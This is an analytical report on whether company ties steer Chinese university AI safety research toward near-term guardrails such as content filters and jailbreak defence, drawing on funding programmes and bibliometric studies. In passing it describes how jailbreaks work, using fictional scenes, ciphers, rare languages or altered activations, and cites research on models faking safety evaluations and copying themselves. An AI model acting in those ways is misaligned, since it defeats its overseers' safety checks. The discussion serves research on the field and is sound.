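# Do industry ties push Chinese academic AI safety research toward near-term guardrails?

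## The claim and the terms it rests on

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. In China most of this work happens in universities, and many of the groups doing it have links to AI companies through joint papers, funding, or shared laboratories. The companies need the chatbots they have on the market to obey the law and withstand abuse. They have less obvious use for research on how to keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's. This raises the suspicion that the links affect what Chinese academics choose to study.

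Put strongly, the claim is that industry ties steer Chinese university groups toward near-term guardrail work, which aims to keep models already in use from producing harmful or forbidden output, and away from long-term safety work, which concerns how to supervise, understand and stay in control of more capable systems. Three separate claims sit inside it:

1. Safety papers with a company author deal with guardrails more often than other Chinese safety papers do.
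2. The company tie causes that difference. Without it, the same groups would have picked other topics.
3. China produces less long-term safety work as a result.

The papers could cluster even if the rest of the claim is false. Companies may seek out professors who already work on jailbreaks, in which case a joint paper reflects a shared interest and doesn't change anyone's plans. Or a company may turn a group toward filters but also supply computers that the group's students use for interpretability, so that long-term work doesn't shrink.

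In this debate, "bias" means a skewed choice of topics, not false results. A paper on jailbreaks can be entirely correct and still belong to a literature that neglects other topics.

### What others have tested or said

As of December 2026, no published study in English or Chinese appears to have tested the claim directly. The nearest thing covers all of AI. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 20,549 papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two large general AI conferences, for the years 2010 to 2023. They read the authors' affiliations off the PDFs and found 1,919 papers that joined academic and company authors. Chinese institutions dominate the list: eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers are in mainland China. (The paper gives nine, but one of them, Nanyang Technological University, is in Singapore.)

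Yamauchi and Katsurai then trained a language model to predict, from the abstract alone, whether a paper had company co-authors. When tested on equal numbers of both kinds of paper, the model was right 61 percent of the time, compared with about half by chance. On the natural mix, where few papers have company co-authors, it did hardly better than always predicting that there were none. They conclude that the content of the two groups differs little.

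That counts only slightly against the clustering claim. Safety papers are a small share of the two conferences, so a tilt among them would barely help a model trained on all the papers. The data also stop in 2023, when Chinese research on the safety of large language models was just beginning. And 61 percent is still better than chance. In the same data, academics are first authors on roughly four in five joint papers, which suggests that universities usually do the writing but doesn't show who chose the subject.

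Two further studies sort safety research by topic, but neither concerns Chinese universities and their company partners. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) divides the published safety work of three companies into 11 categories and analyses the companies' incentives. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares corporate and academic work on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up about 20 percent of the corporate papers and 14 percent of the academic ones, after adjustment for shared authorship. The corporate safety papers concentrated on alignment (shaping a model's behaviour to fit human intentions and values) and testing, while risks that appear after a product's release consistently had low priority. This last finding counts against the assumption that companies always favour the problems of products already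 on sale.

Parts of the claim are already in circulation. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* collects notes by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin writes there that the leading Chinese AI developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. If so, these companies would probably want academic partners to work on near-term guardrails. But his evidence comes from conversations with unnamed people around one conference, and it concerns the companies, not whether professors go along with what they want.

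Other testimony from the same summer suggests the opposite. In *Nathan Goes to China*, the host of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution describes a run of recent Chinese papers on deception, self-replication and interpretability that he found matched Western work almost one for one. A handful of papers picked by a visitor can't show how common such work is, but they do rule out any version of the claim in which Chinese researchers have abandoned the long-term topics.

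### Guardrails and long-term work

Near-term guardrail work takes in four topics, and *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), the editorial to a Chinese journal's special issue on large models and safety, supplies a plain case of each. (The title means roughly "Large models, both good and evil".)

Content safety is keeping a model from producing banned or harmful text or images, which in China includes politically prohibited content. One team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained a model to judge whether an internet meme is offensive and explain why. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids. For example, a user might put a forbidden question in a fictional scene, a cipher or a little-used language. Jailbreak defence is any method of making the model refuse such inputs, such as further training on jailbreaks that have worked before. A filter runs outside the model, checks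 both the user's request and the model's answer, and blocks or corrects what it flags. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score how safely a model behaves. For one called JADE-DB, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai automatically reworked human-written questions to make them more likely to cause unsafe responses, while keeping their meaning.

Long-term safety work also has four topics. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, cites early attempts, including work by Yang Yaodong of Peking University on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker system corrects a stronger one. Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. The survey also cites another Peking University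 group, which read the state of a language model's "beliefs" from its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works.

Deception research is the study of whether a model misleads the people who use or test it. A Chinese example from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution is *Evaluation Faking*, a 2025 paper on whether models behave differently during a safety test. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The podcast's example is a 2024 paper on AI systems that copy themselves, which would make them harder to shut down.

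Much safety research fits neither list, including watermarks for machine-written text, methods for making a model forget something, and controls on the misuse of AI in chemistry. Alignment is the largest such case. It was the most common research direction in Concordia's 2024 survey, and it covers both routine training for polite behavior and the first attempts at scalable oversight. Anyone who counts papers has to decide how to classify alignment, and that decision alone could create or erase a tilt toward guardrails.

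### Why the line is hard to draw

The definitions mix the method a paper uses with the failure it addresses, and these often put the same paper in different categories. Interpretability, for example, is a method. A researcher who finds the internal signal that accompanies a harmful request can use it to understand the model or to build a better content filter. Attackers use interpretability too. The special issue's editorial describes jailbreaks that alter a model's internal activations to disable its safety mechanism. All of these papers count as long-term safety work if classified by method, but most count as guardrail work if classified by purpose.

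Benchmarks are also hard to classify, because a test set can check for insults or for scheming. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, includes tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", and DeceptionBench, a Chinese benchmark from October 2025, covers only deception. Someone relying on a keyword search could easily make the mistake of counting both as guardrails because they are benchmarks.

People also disagree about how important near-term work is. Someone who fears that AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen will not see jailbreak defence as a minor commercial task, because a model's refusal to help is only useful if the model is hard to trick. *The State of AI Safety in China* counts resistance to attack among its frontier safety topics, alongside alignment and interpretability. "Near-term" describes which models the work is for, not how much it matters, so a group that moves from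 interpretability to jailbreaks has not necessarily moved to less valuable work.

A fair count would therefore sort papers by the failure they address and show how the result changes when borderline papers are moved to the other category.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English-speaking researchers usually use "safety" for harm that AI systems cause through accident or misuse, and "security" for attacks on the systems themselves. Concordia AI had to draw this distinction itself for its 2024 survey, which excludes data security, the protection of model files from theft, and the physical security of AI facilities, but includes misuse of AI for cyberattacks and the resistance of models to hostile inputs.

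Official usage also gives the word a political meaning. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a standard from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, that lists 31 main risks under AI safety, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Triolo, in the notes by Graylin and colleagues, observes that *anquan* has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control, though he sees this starting to change. One sign of change came in September 2026, when Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, ran a headline that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks.

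The special issue shows how the broad meaning affects a count. It has two overview articles and ten others. One of the ten, from Beihang University, is about running a model on encrypted data quickly enough to be practical. Another, from Guangzhou University, has "deception" in its title, but it is about planting decoys in a computer network to deceive hackers. A search for Chinese papers on deception would wrongly include it.

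Suppose a narrow count finds 100 safety papers, 20 of them on long-term topics. Adding 100 papers on encryption and network defence, which also count as *anquan*, cuts the long-term share from 20 percent to 10 percent, even though no researcher has changed topics. If companies also happen to sponsor a lot of security research, the broad count will show a lower long-term share among company papers, even if the companies steered no one away from long-term work.

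None of the ten articles in the special issue is about scalable oversight or loss of control. According to the editorial, all ten have lead authors at universities or state research institutes, and only one of the overviews comes from a company, the model developer Zhipu. So a tilt toward near-term work can appear even where academics nominally lead the research. This is some reason for caution about blaming companies, but the evidence is limited to one issue of one journal, from May 2024. Its articles were chosen partly for variety, and the editorial does not list co-authors' employers.

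### Who does the research

According to The Cognitive Revolution, China has no real counterpart to the American nonprofits that built much of the Western AI safety field, and universities do the equivalent work. Tsinghua University in Beijing has several active groups, including Huang Minlie's, which works on conversational AI. Tsinghua also launched an AI safety hub in July 2026. Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities have well-known groups too.

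State-backed laboratories also do this research, and they don't fit neatly into either academia or industry. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own large models, runs a widely used model-testing platform called OpenCompass, and studies safety topics including interpretability. Triolo points out that it is a model developer, a government-supported research institution and a commercial operation, and that it may end up evaluating its competitors' models. A paper by a university and Shanghai AI Laboratory has no company author in the usual sense, even though the laboratory has commercial interests. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a national network that joins Tsinghua to such laboratories and to research bodies under the industry ministry. Some of its members test models both for output that the government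 considers harmful to the country's image and for dangers that would worry any government, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals.

Company teams vary widely. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has had a Responsible AI team whose paper on making language models forget information was on an American safety organisation's list of the best of 2023, though the staff who did the work were in the United States. In August 2026 the company reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), its work consists of finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality, which few Western researchers would call safety research. The companies are also not all Chinese. Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing-based arm of an American firm, had more joint papers in Yamauchi and Katsurai's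 conference data than any other company laboratory, with 612 compared with Alibaba's 544.

### What counts as a tie

An industry tie is any link between a university group and a company. The most visible kind is co-authorship, as when researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI, a team at Tencent, wrote together about hidden triggers planted in AI agents. A company may also fund a project, a student or a professorship, or run a standing joint laboratory with the university. Someone may hold a shared post, working for both. A professor or the university may hold equity in the company, for instance a start-up that grew out of the group's research. A company may also supply data or computing power that the group could not easily get elsewhere.

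Co-authorship is by far the easiest of these ties to count, because papers list their authors' affiliations. A paper counts as industry-linked here if at least one author lists a company as an affiliation. But papers from a group funded mainly by company grants will be counted as having no tie if the group publishes only under its university's name. If the grants do shape the group's choice of topics, the difference between the two sets of papers will understate the real effect.

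## How a company tie could change what a lab studies, and how one could tell

Grants are the most direct way for a company to influence what a lab studies, but companies also offer data, computing time and jobs. Each would favour somewhat different topics and leave different traces in the public record.

### Routes from tie to topic

Chinese technology companies often fund academics by publishing a list of problems and inviting proposals. The Rhino-Bird Fund, which Tencent runs with the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, works this way. Under CCF's 2023 rules, each applicant picked one of 28 topics and competed for 150,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $21,000 to $28,000) and a year of collaboration. Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, has a similar fund. The fund's reviewers judge proposals partly on how well they match the company's needs, according to CCF's 2021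 guide.

Funding of this kind should favour the topics on the funder's list. Tencent's 2025 list for university applicants has 39 topics. One is for a model that reasons step by step before it judges whether a text is harmful, and another includes making AI-generated content comply with the rules. Both are near-term guardrail work, and no title on the list mentions scalable oversight, deception or loss of control. But most of the topics have nothing to do with safety, and they range from video search and advertising to payment by palm scan and the underground storage of carbon dioxide. Ant's latest call is similar. NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026) lists 26 topics, and the closest to safety is a framework for evaluating how controllable AI agents are. Such funding may therefore mainly draw people out of safety research altogether, which a study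 that counts only safety papers would miss.

The lists also leave applicants some freedom. Tencent lets them go beyond its suggested research directions, and its 2023 list included a topic on large models that left the subject open.

This route is the easiest to trace because both funds require papers to carry a set phrase, such as "Sponsored by CCF-Ant Research Fund". A text search can find these papers even when no author works for the company. Direct contracts are harder to find, although some professors list them. For example, Ding Ning's project page at Xi'an Jiaotong University lists a project funded by ByteDance from December 2024 to December 2025 on testing and improving the safety of large models.

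Access to data is a subtler inducement. A company that runs a chatbot has records of what millions of people type into it, including their attempts to trick it, and no university can collect anything similar. These records are ideal for studying content safety and jailbreaks, but of little use for studying how a far more capable system would behave. Tencent offers de-identified data with several of its 2023 topics, and its visiting scholar programme gives academics access to real products and data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that companies can choose what they share and with whom, and that the chosen academics then have an advantage because top journals favour large datasets. A sign of this influence is a paper whose data or model nobody outside the company can obtain.

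Computing time can be used on any topic, but free use of a company's processors ought to help long-term work more, because training many models to see how deception arises takes more computing than trying jailbreaks on a finished model. The effect depends heavily on the terms. According to CCF's note on the computing pool, winners of Tencent's 2022 grants could apply for cloud servers with GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run. For some topics on the 2023 list, labs got access to Tencent's processors by sending students to the company as interns. Computing time that comes with a set topic makes that topic more attractive without helping the rest of the lab's work. Signs that a lab used a company's computing time are thanks for cloud credits in a paper's acknowledgements and experiments too large for the university's own machines.

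Internships can also change topics more directly. A student who spends six months with a company's content-safety team will probably write a paper on content safety, often with a footnote mentioning the internship. The prospect of a job can influence students even in labs with no company ties. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. If Chinese students have similar plans, some may choose jailbreak defence because it will look good to an employer. That choice would leave no trace of company influence, and it would occur in linked and unlinked labs alike, so a comparison between them would understate the influence of companies.

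Some research contracts let the company review papers before publication. The published guides to the Tencent and Ant funds don't mention this right, but they require applicants to be able to sign confidentiality agreements and leave the details to individual contracts. A company that could block papers would presumably block those that embarrass its own products. That would favour research on defences over attacks, and tests of competitors' models over tests of its own. It wouldn't clearly favour guardrails over long-term topics, since a successful jailbreak of the company's chatbot is as embarrassing as proof that the chatbot deceives its testers. The evidence would mostly consist of funded projects with no publication, long publication delays, and papers whose authors removed the names of the tested models.

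Finally, companies like quick results that they can measure. In a 2025 request for university partners, which concerned network security, China Mobile Hong Kong asked for two conference papers and software that would cut the staff time needed for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a network) by 30 percent by November 2025 and by 60 percent by June 2026. The cybersecurity firm NSFOCUS, whose one-year grants cover AI security among other fields, has reviewers consider market prospects, specific technical indicators and the number of deliverables, according to CCF (2024). Jailbreak defence suits such terms. After a year, a project could report, for example, that its method cut the share of successful attacks from 40 percent to 10 percent, while a project on whether a model has hidden goals may have nothing to report.

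A lab's preference for measurable problems is weak evidence of company influence. Contracts with numerical targets would be an obvious sign of that influence, but state funders set such targets too. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's 2025 call for its Explorer Plan, a state programme for basic research, includes a project on corrosion in nuclear materials that must reach a prediction accuracy above 85 percent.

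### Routes toward long-term work

A tie can also make long-term work possible. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and several Chinese companies publish these for anyone to download. But companies seldom publish the copies saved during training, the training data, or the records of which behaviour the training rewarded. Researchers need these to find out when a model begins to mislead its testers. Research on scalable oversight has a similar need, because a method for supervising strong models is best tested while someone is training one. A lab without a company partner can run small versions of these experiments, but it can't check whether the results hold for the largest models.

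Some companies also fund research on long-term questions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, whose backers include Google DeepMind, supports basic research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. Its grants are worth up to $1 million over one to two years and are open to applicants worldwide, according to the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. By comparison, Ant's 2026 grants are worth 300,000 yuan each, roughly $40,000, for one year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American AI developers, lists a project to detect scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues its own aims, among the recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. These examples show that company money can support long-term work, but they are poor evidence of what Chinese companies would pay for. Pooled funds like these also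 give a single company less say than a direct contract does.

The closest Chinese examples are modest. Ant's topics included explainable machine learning for finance in 2020 and the interpretability of algorithms' results in 2021. Judging by the titles, the aim was probably to explain individual decisions, such as why a system flagged a payment as fraud. That is very different from working out a language model's goals, although some of the methods may carry over. In its 2025 topic on harmful text, Tencent asks researchers to make the model's reasoning easier to read, which would also help anyone trying to supervise a model.

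### Selection against agenda influence

If a careful count did find more guardrail work among industry-linked papers, the cause could be selection or agenda influence. Selection means that companies choose partners who already work on what the companies want. Agenda influence means that a tie causes a group to study something it would not otherwise have studied.

Tencent certainly selects the academics it works with. Its visiting scholar programme is mainly for academics who have already worked well with the company, and it takes no open applications. Under CCF's 2022 rules, follow-on money from the Rhino-Bird Fund goes to projects in which a Tencent team and a scholar have chosen each other. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) notes that having a conflict of interest does not imply acting on it.

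Selection alone can create a large gap between industry-linked papers and others. Suppose there are 100 Chinese safety papers, 40 of them industry-linked and 60 not. Some come from applied-security groups, which mostly study attacks and defences, and the rest from alignment groups. The table gives the hypothetical number of guardrail papers in each category.

| Type of group (invented data) | Guardrail papers among linked papers | Guardrail papers among unlinked papers |
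|---|---|---|
| Applied security | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| Alignment | 2 of 8 (25%) | 11 of 44 (25%) |
| All groups | 30 of 40 (75%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Within each type of group, linked and unlinked papers are equally likely to be about guardrails. Applied-security groups, for example, write about them seven times out of eight whether or not a company is involved. The gap of 33 percentage points in the bottom row comes entirely from the mix of groups, since applied-security groups wrote 80 percent of the linked papers but only 27 percent of the unlinked ones. One would expect these numbers if companies simply sought out security specialists, without any professors changing what they study.

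Comparing only groups of the same type can miss an effect of company ties. The example takes each group's type as fixed, but a tie might be what turned a group into an applied one. Suppose that 16 of the 32 linked applied-security papers came from groups that did alignment research until they signed with a company, and that 14 of those 16 were about guardrails, the usual rate for applied groups. At the alignment groups' usual rate of 25 percent, only 4 of the 16 would have been about guardrails. The ties would then be responsible for 10 of the 30 linked guardrail papers, but the table would still show no gap within either type.

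Classifying groups by what they did before their first tie reveals the hidden effect. In the altered example, groups that began in alignment wrote 24 linked papers, and 16 of them (67 percent) were on guardrails, compared with 25 percent for unlinked alignment groups. Anyone who sorts labs by their current websites or recent papers will unknowingly classify them by work that the tie may already have changed.

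Selection can also tilt the field toward guardrails, even if no group changes its topic. If companies pick guardrail groups and fund them, those groups can hire more students and write more papers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) raises this possibility for a popular topic in its own field, but acknowledges that it cannot show that funding redirected anyone. In China, such growth would lower the share of long-term safety work, but the amount of that work would fall only if the growing groups took students or state money from the groups doing it.

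### Designs that could separate the two

One way to look for agenda influence is to record labs' topics for several years before and after their first company tie, and to compare them with similar labs that never had one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that guardrail work rises from 30 to 60 percent of papers in labs that gain a tie, and from 30 to 50 percent in the others over the same years. The estimated effect of a tie is 10 percentage points rather than 30, because guardrail work also rose by 20 points in the labs without one. This comparison is essential in China, where chatbots and new legal duties for the companies that run them arrived almost together in 2023.

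This design assumes that the two sets of labs would have moved in parallel without the ties. That assumption can fail if a professor first becomes interested in jailbreaks and then looks for a company to pay for the work. A partial check is whether topics were already shifting before the tie began. A stronger sign that the company influenced the agenda would be a shift that starts some months after the money arrives, since papers take time to write, and fades once the money stops. Three-year arrangements would allow a test of both. One example is the joint centre on AI and security that Ant set up with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which Liu Gongshen's project page dates from December 2023 to December 2026.

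The data needed are complete publication lists, topic labels assigned by someone who didn't know who funded the work, and the date of each lab's first tie. The dates are difficult to establish because affiliations reveal a tie only when a joint paper appears, perhaps a year after the work began. Acknowledgements, grant announcements and professors' project pages can fill some of the gaps. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured company funding across AI research and released the data and code, which are a starting point for analysing acknowledgements.

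Two problems would remain even with good data. Few Chinese labs studied the safety of large language models before 2023, so for many of them the "before" period would cover work on image recognition or privacy. Companies can also influence unlinked labs. The state runs Shanghai's Explorer Plan, but companies propose the research topics and judge the results. If labs with no company tie take these grants, the comparison will make ties look less influential than they are.

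A second possibility is to compare papers by the same anchor author, meaning one of the last two or three authors listed on a paper, who usually direct the work. If an anchor author's industry-linked papers are mostly about guardrails and the same author's other papers are not, then the author's general tastes and skills can't explain the difference. This comparison needs authors with several papers of each kind, along with affiliations, acknowledgements and a reliable way to tell apart the many Chinese researchers whose names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

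But the result would be hard to interpret. A professor may do jailbreak research with a company and interpretability research on a state grant. The National Natural Science Foundation of China's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, for instance, includes a programme that funds work on explainable AI. The professor's two sets of papers would then differ sharply even if the professor had always intended to do both kinds of research. The comparison could also miss a real effect. If a tie shifts the whole lab's interests toward guardrails, the unlinked papers will shift along with the linked ones, and the comparison will show no difference.

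The most convincing evidence would come from comparing applicants who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be much alike, and both wanted the tie. If the winners' later papers contain more guardrail work, the grant is the likely cause. The Rhino-Bird Fund looks suitable, since a panel of academics and company experts decides who wins. The study would need the names of the unsuccessful applicants and the panel's scores or rankings, which only CCF and Tencent could supply.

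In 2022, applicants who missed the fund's main grant could still win 50,000 yuan to develop a patent, which Tencent would then co-own, according to CCF's description of this smaller award. Some of the supposedly unlinked group therefore had a tie to Tencent. The 2023 guide doesn't offer that award, but unsuccessful applicants could apply again the next year, and some of them may have won. The sample would also be small, because Tencent planned only 20 to 30 grants in 2023, and none of the four topics under network and information security that year concerned the safety of AI models. A useful study would have to pool several years and several companies' funds.

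Even then, comparing winners with near-winners would measure only part of the influence. A researcher who designs a content safety project to suit a company's list, and narrowly fails to win, may pursue it anyway. The list has changed that person's research, but the comparison would not detect the change.

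## Studies of company influence on research in other fields and countries

Testing whether companies influence research agendas requires long records of who worked with whom and on what. The life sciences have such records, and medical researchers have argued about company influence for decades. The literature on AI is newer and mostly about American companies, but two studies deal directly with safety research.

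### Medicine and food

Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney searched three scientific databases for studies, in any field, of how company sponsorship affects the choice of research topics. Their search, which ran to September 2017, found 36 articles. In 19 of them, researchers compared topics by sponsor and found that companies tend to favour products, processes and activities that can be sold. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) gives examples. Medical companies pay for research on profitable drugs and devices. Food companies pay for more research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than on whole diets.

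If the claim about China is right, the same pattern should appear there, with jailbreak defence in place of the drug. But each of the 19 studies looked at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether industry ties changed researchers' agendas or formed with researchers who already had those agendas. Fabbri's team grouped the studies by theme and did not pool their numbers, so the review does not estimate the overall size of the effect.

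Another seven articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These documents are better evidence of influence on research agendas because they record what the companies were trying to do. The companies wanted research that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, and they promoted it through conferences and committees. This motive doesn't fit AI very well. A sugar company has good reason to fear research on sugar and obesity. A chatbot developer may see little profit in research on scalable oversight, but it has no similar reason to want the research stopped, apart from the occasional embarrassing result about its own model.

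Food research also shows how funding can favour one topic over another without anyone forbidding either. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that in a study of projects sponsored by food companies, 40 percent dealt with lack of physical activity and 10 percent with highly processed food. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre belonging to Mars had disclosed enough detail for the analysis, so the percentages describe only their projects. The study also doesn't show what the same scientists would have studied with other funding.

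The last ten articles in the review asked researchers about their own experience. Those with company funding tended to move toward applied work, but researchers' opinions on whether companies should shape research largely depended on whether they took company money. In an American survey from 1986, 30 percent of life scientists with company funding had considered commercial potential when choosing projects, compared with 7 percent of those without it. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006) cite this survey in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction* and point out that scientists' interests could instead influence who funds them.

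*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that surveys can also miss influence that scientists don't notice. It reports some studies finding that ties to companies skew academic research agendas and others finding no significant skew.

### Life scientists who patent

Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate selection from influence. They took a random sample of people with American doctorates in fields that contribute to biotechnology, kept the 3,862 who made careers in universities or public research institutes, and followed them between 1968 and 1999. About 12 percent (473) obtained at least one patent. Patenting is a step toward commerce similar to having a company tie, though not the same, and companies owned 342 of the 1,372 patents.

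The study measured topics by the words in the titles of scientific papers. A word scored high if scientists who already had patents used it more than those who didn't. Each scientist then received a score for each year, based on the titles of their papers that year. The word scores came from the year before, so a change in a scientist's score reflected that person's own choices and not a new fashion among patent holders.

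Selection into patenting was strong. Scientists with scores in the top quarter were 36 to 40 percent more likely to apply for a patent the following year, and applications also tended to follow a burst of publications. Comparing scientists before and after their first patent would therefore be misleading, because many scientists' work had already begun to change by then.

The study dealt with this by giving some scientists more weight than others. In an invented example, 100 of 200 scientists have recently done commercial-looking work. Of those 100, 50 go on to patent, compared with 10 of the other 100. As a result, 50 of the 60 patenters already leaned toward commerce, compared with 50 of the 140 scientists who didn't patent.

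The next step is to count each scientist as one divided by the probability of what that person actually did. A patenter from the commercial half had a probability of 0.5 and counts as 2 people. A patenter from the other half had a probability of 0.1 and counts as 10. Non-patenters count as 2 in the commercial half and about 1.1 in the other half. Each of the four groups now adds up to 100, so patenters and non-patenters have the same mix of earlier interests. If their later topics still differ, the patent is a more plausible cause. The real calculation multiplied such probabilities year by year, used many more characteristics, and corrected for scientists who left academia.

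After this weighting, the title-word score was 8.8 percent higher once a scientist had started to patent. The proportion of papers with a company co-author rose by 29.4 percent relative to its earlier level. The share of company authors in the journals where patenters published was also 4.2 percent higher. Patenting therefore seems to have moved scientists modestly toward commercial questions.

Scientists who patented also published more, by roughly 22 to 27 percent depending on the method. Their mix of topics could therefore shift toward commercial ones without any drop in their work on earlier topics. The published version, *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction* (2009), still suggests that patenters may be shifting toward commercial questions, but it calls the common fear that patenting harms public research misplaced.

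The method has one serious weakness, which the paper acknowledges. It can correct only for differences that appear in the data. If a scientist turns to commercial problems and files a patent before publishing any paper that reflects the change, the method will wrongly attribute the change to the patent. The paper tests how large hidden differences would have to be to overturn its results, but the test seems to concern the number of papers, not their topics.

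### AI research before the chatbots

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos measured the range of topics in AI preprints. The range widened as deep learning spread, then leveled off and perhaps began to shrink. Companies covered a narrower range than universities and public bodies did, and focused on language, computer vision and information retrieval.

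They found that elite American universities that collaborate actively with companies had comparatively narrow research profiles. The companies may have narrowed the universities' research, or universities with narrow profiles may be more likely to work with companies. A narrow profile can also centre on any subject, including interpretability.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson documented companies' growing role in AI research in *Science* in 2023. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a follow-up published by the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the main figures. At ten leading AI conferences, the share of papers with a company co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Across 20 standard performance tests, companies, alone or with a university, had the leading model 26 percent of the time in 2013 and 90 percent of the time in 2022.

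These figures measure how much research companies take part in, not how they affect its direction. The follow-up makes an indirect argument that they do affect it. Researchers try to beat the best scores on popular tests, so whoever holds those scores can influence what others work on next. If so, companies can shape the agenda of academics who have no ties to them. The MIT project behind the follow-up had grants from Microsoft and IBM, among others, and its researchers still publicly expressed concern about corporate dominance.

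### Safety research at Western companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams collected safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They included papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. They found 80 and assigned each to one category based on its title and abstract. The right-hand column of the table compares their categories with guardrail and long-term work, a distinction they did not use.

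| Category in Delaney and colleagues | Papers | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Both |
| Interpretability | 19 | Long-term work |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Mostly guardrails |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities or aims | 9 | Both |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Long-term work |
| Honesty | 3 | Long-term work |
| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 | Long-term work |
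| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | Neither |
| Small models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Long-term work |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Neither |
| Control of models that may be untrustworthy | 0 | Long-term work |

On this reading, 28 of the 80 papers (35 percent) are long-term work. Including the whole human-feedback category would raise the share to 74 percent, but would overstate it, because the category includes routine methods for making chatbots more helpful as well as early research on scalable oversight, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges.

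The table cannot show how companies divide their effort between guardrails and long-term work, because Delaney and colleagues only counted research relevant to large-scale harm from misuse or accidents. They left out studies of hate speech or privacy violations in a chatbot's answers. They also suspect that companies keep some robustness research private to avoid helping attackers. Still, three companies published at least 28 papers in 31 months on subjects that company ties supposedly discourage. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers.

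*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss and colleagues, compares five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) with six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for safety-related words and used a language model to discard false matches, which left 1,178 papers. A language model then put each paper into one of eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received credit in proportion to its number of authors.

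According to the text, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the universities'. (An appendix table seems to imply 20 and 14 percent, but its row for "all" papers appears to leave out the safety papers.) Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. They also wrote about 53 papers on misinformation, compared with the companies' 8, although they published only a little over twice as many generative AI papers overall.

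The most surprising finding for the debate about China is that only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, the most obvious kind of guardrail work. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' neglect of deployed products on commercial incentives, but also on a preoccupation with existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They say this outlook spread through company research and eventually reached universities. They don't test that explanation, but their complaint is almost the reverse of the one about China, which is that industry ties push academic research toward near-term guardrails.

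The categories limit what one can conclude from this. "Alignment" includes deception and power-seeking as well as ordinary helpfulness training. Jailbreaks have no separate category, and attacks on models fall under privacy and security. Some guardrail papers are therefore probably counted under other categories.

The low number for filtering may also reflect what companies choose to publish. They run filters on their products and presumably work to improve them. If much of this work stays private in the United States, similar work in China could still be published through joint projects with universities, since academics need publications. Publishing habits could then explain part of any excess of guardrail papers among industry-linked Chinese papers, even if no professor had changed subject.

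### Does a company tie push toward guardrails by itself?

A company has far more control over its own employees than over a professor with a grant, so if company ties naturally led researchers to guardrails, the effect should be strongest among employees. Yet employees of Western companies have published a good deal on interpretability and some early work on oversight. Company ties therefore need not push researchers toward guardrails, and the direction must depend on what the particular company wants.

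This objection has a gap, because a company could keep long-term research in-house and give its university partners small product problems. The two studies can't rule that out. Delaney and colleagues looked only at company papers, and Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between universities and the companies they studied. Neither study compared university groups that had company ties to those that didn't.

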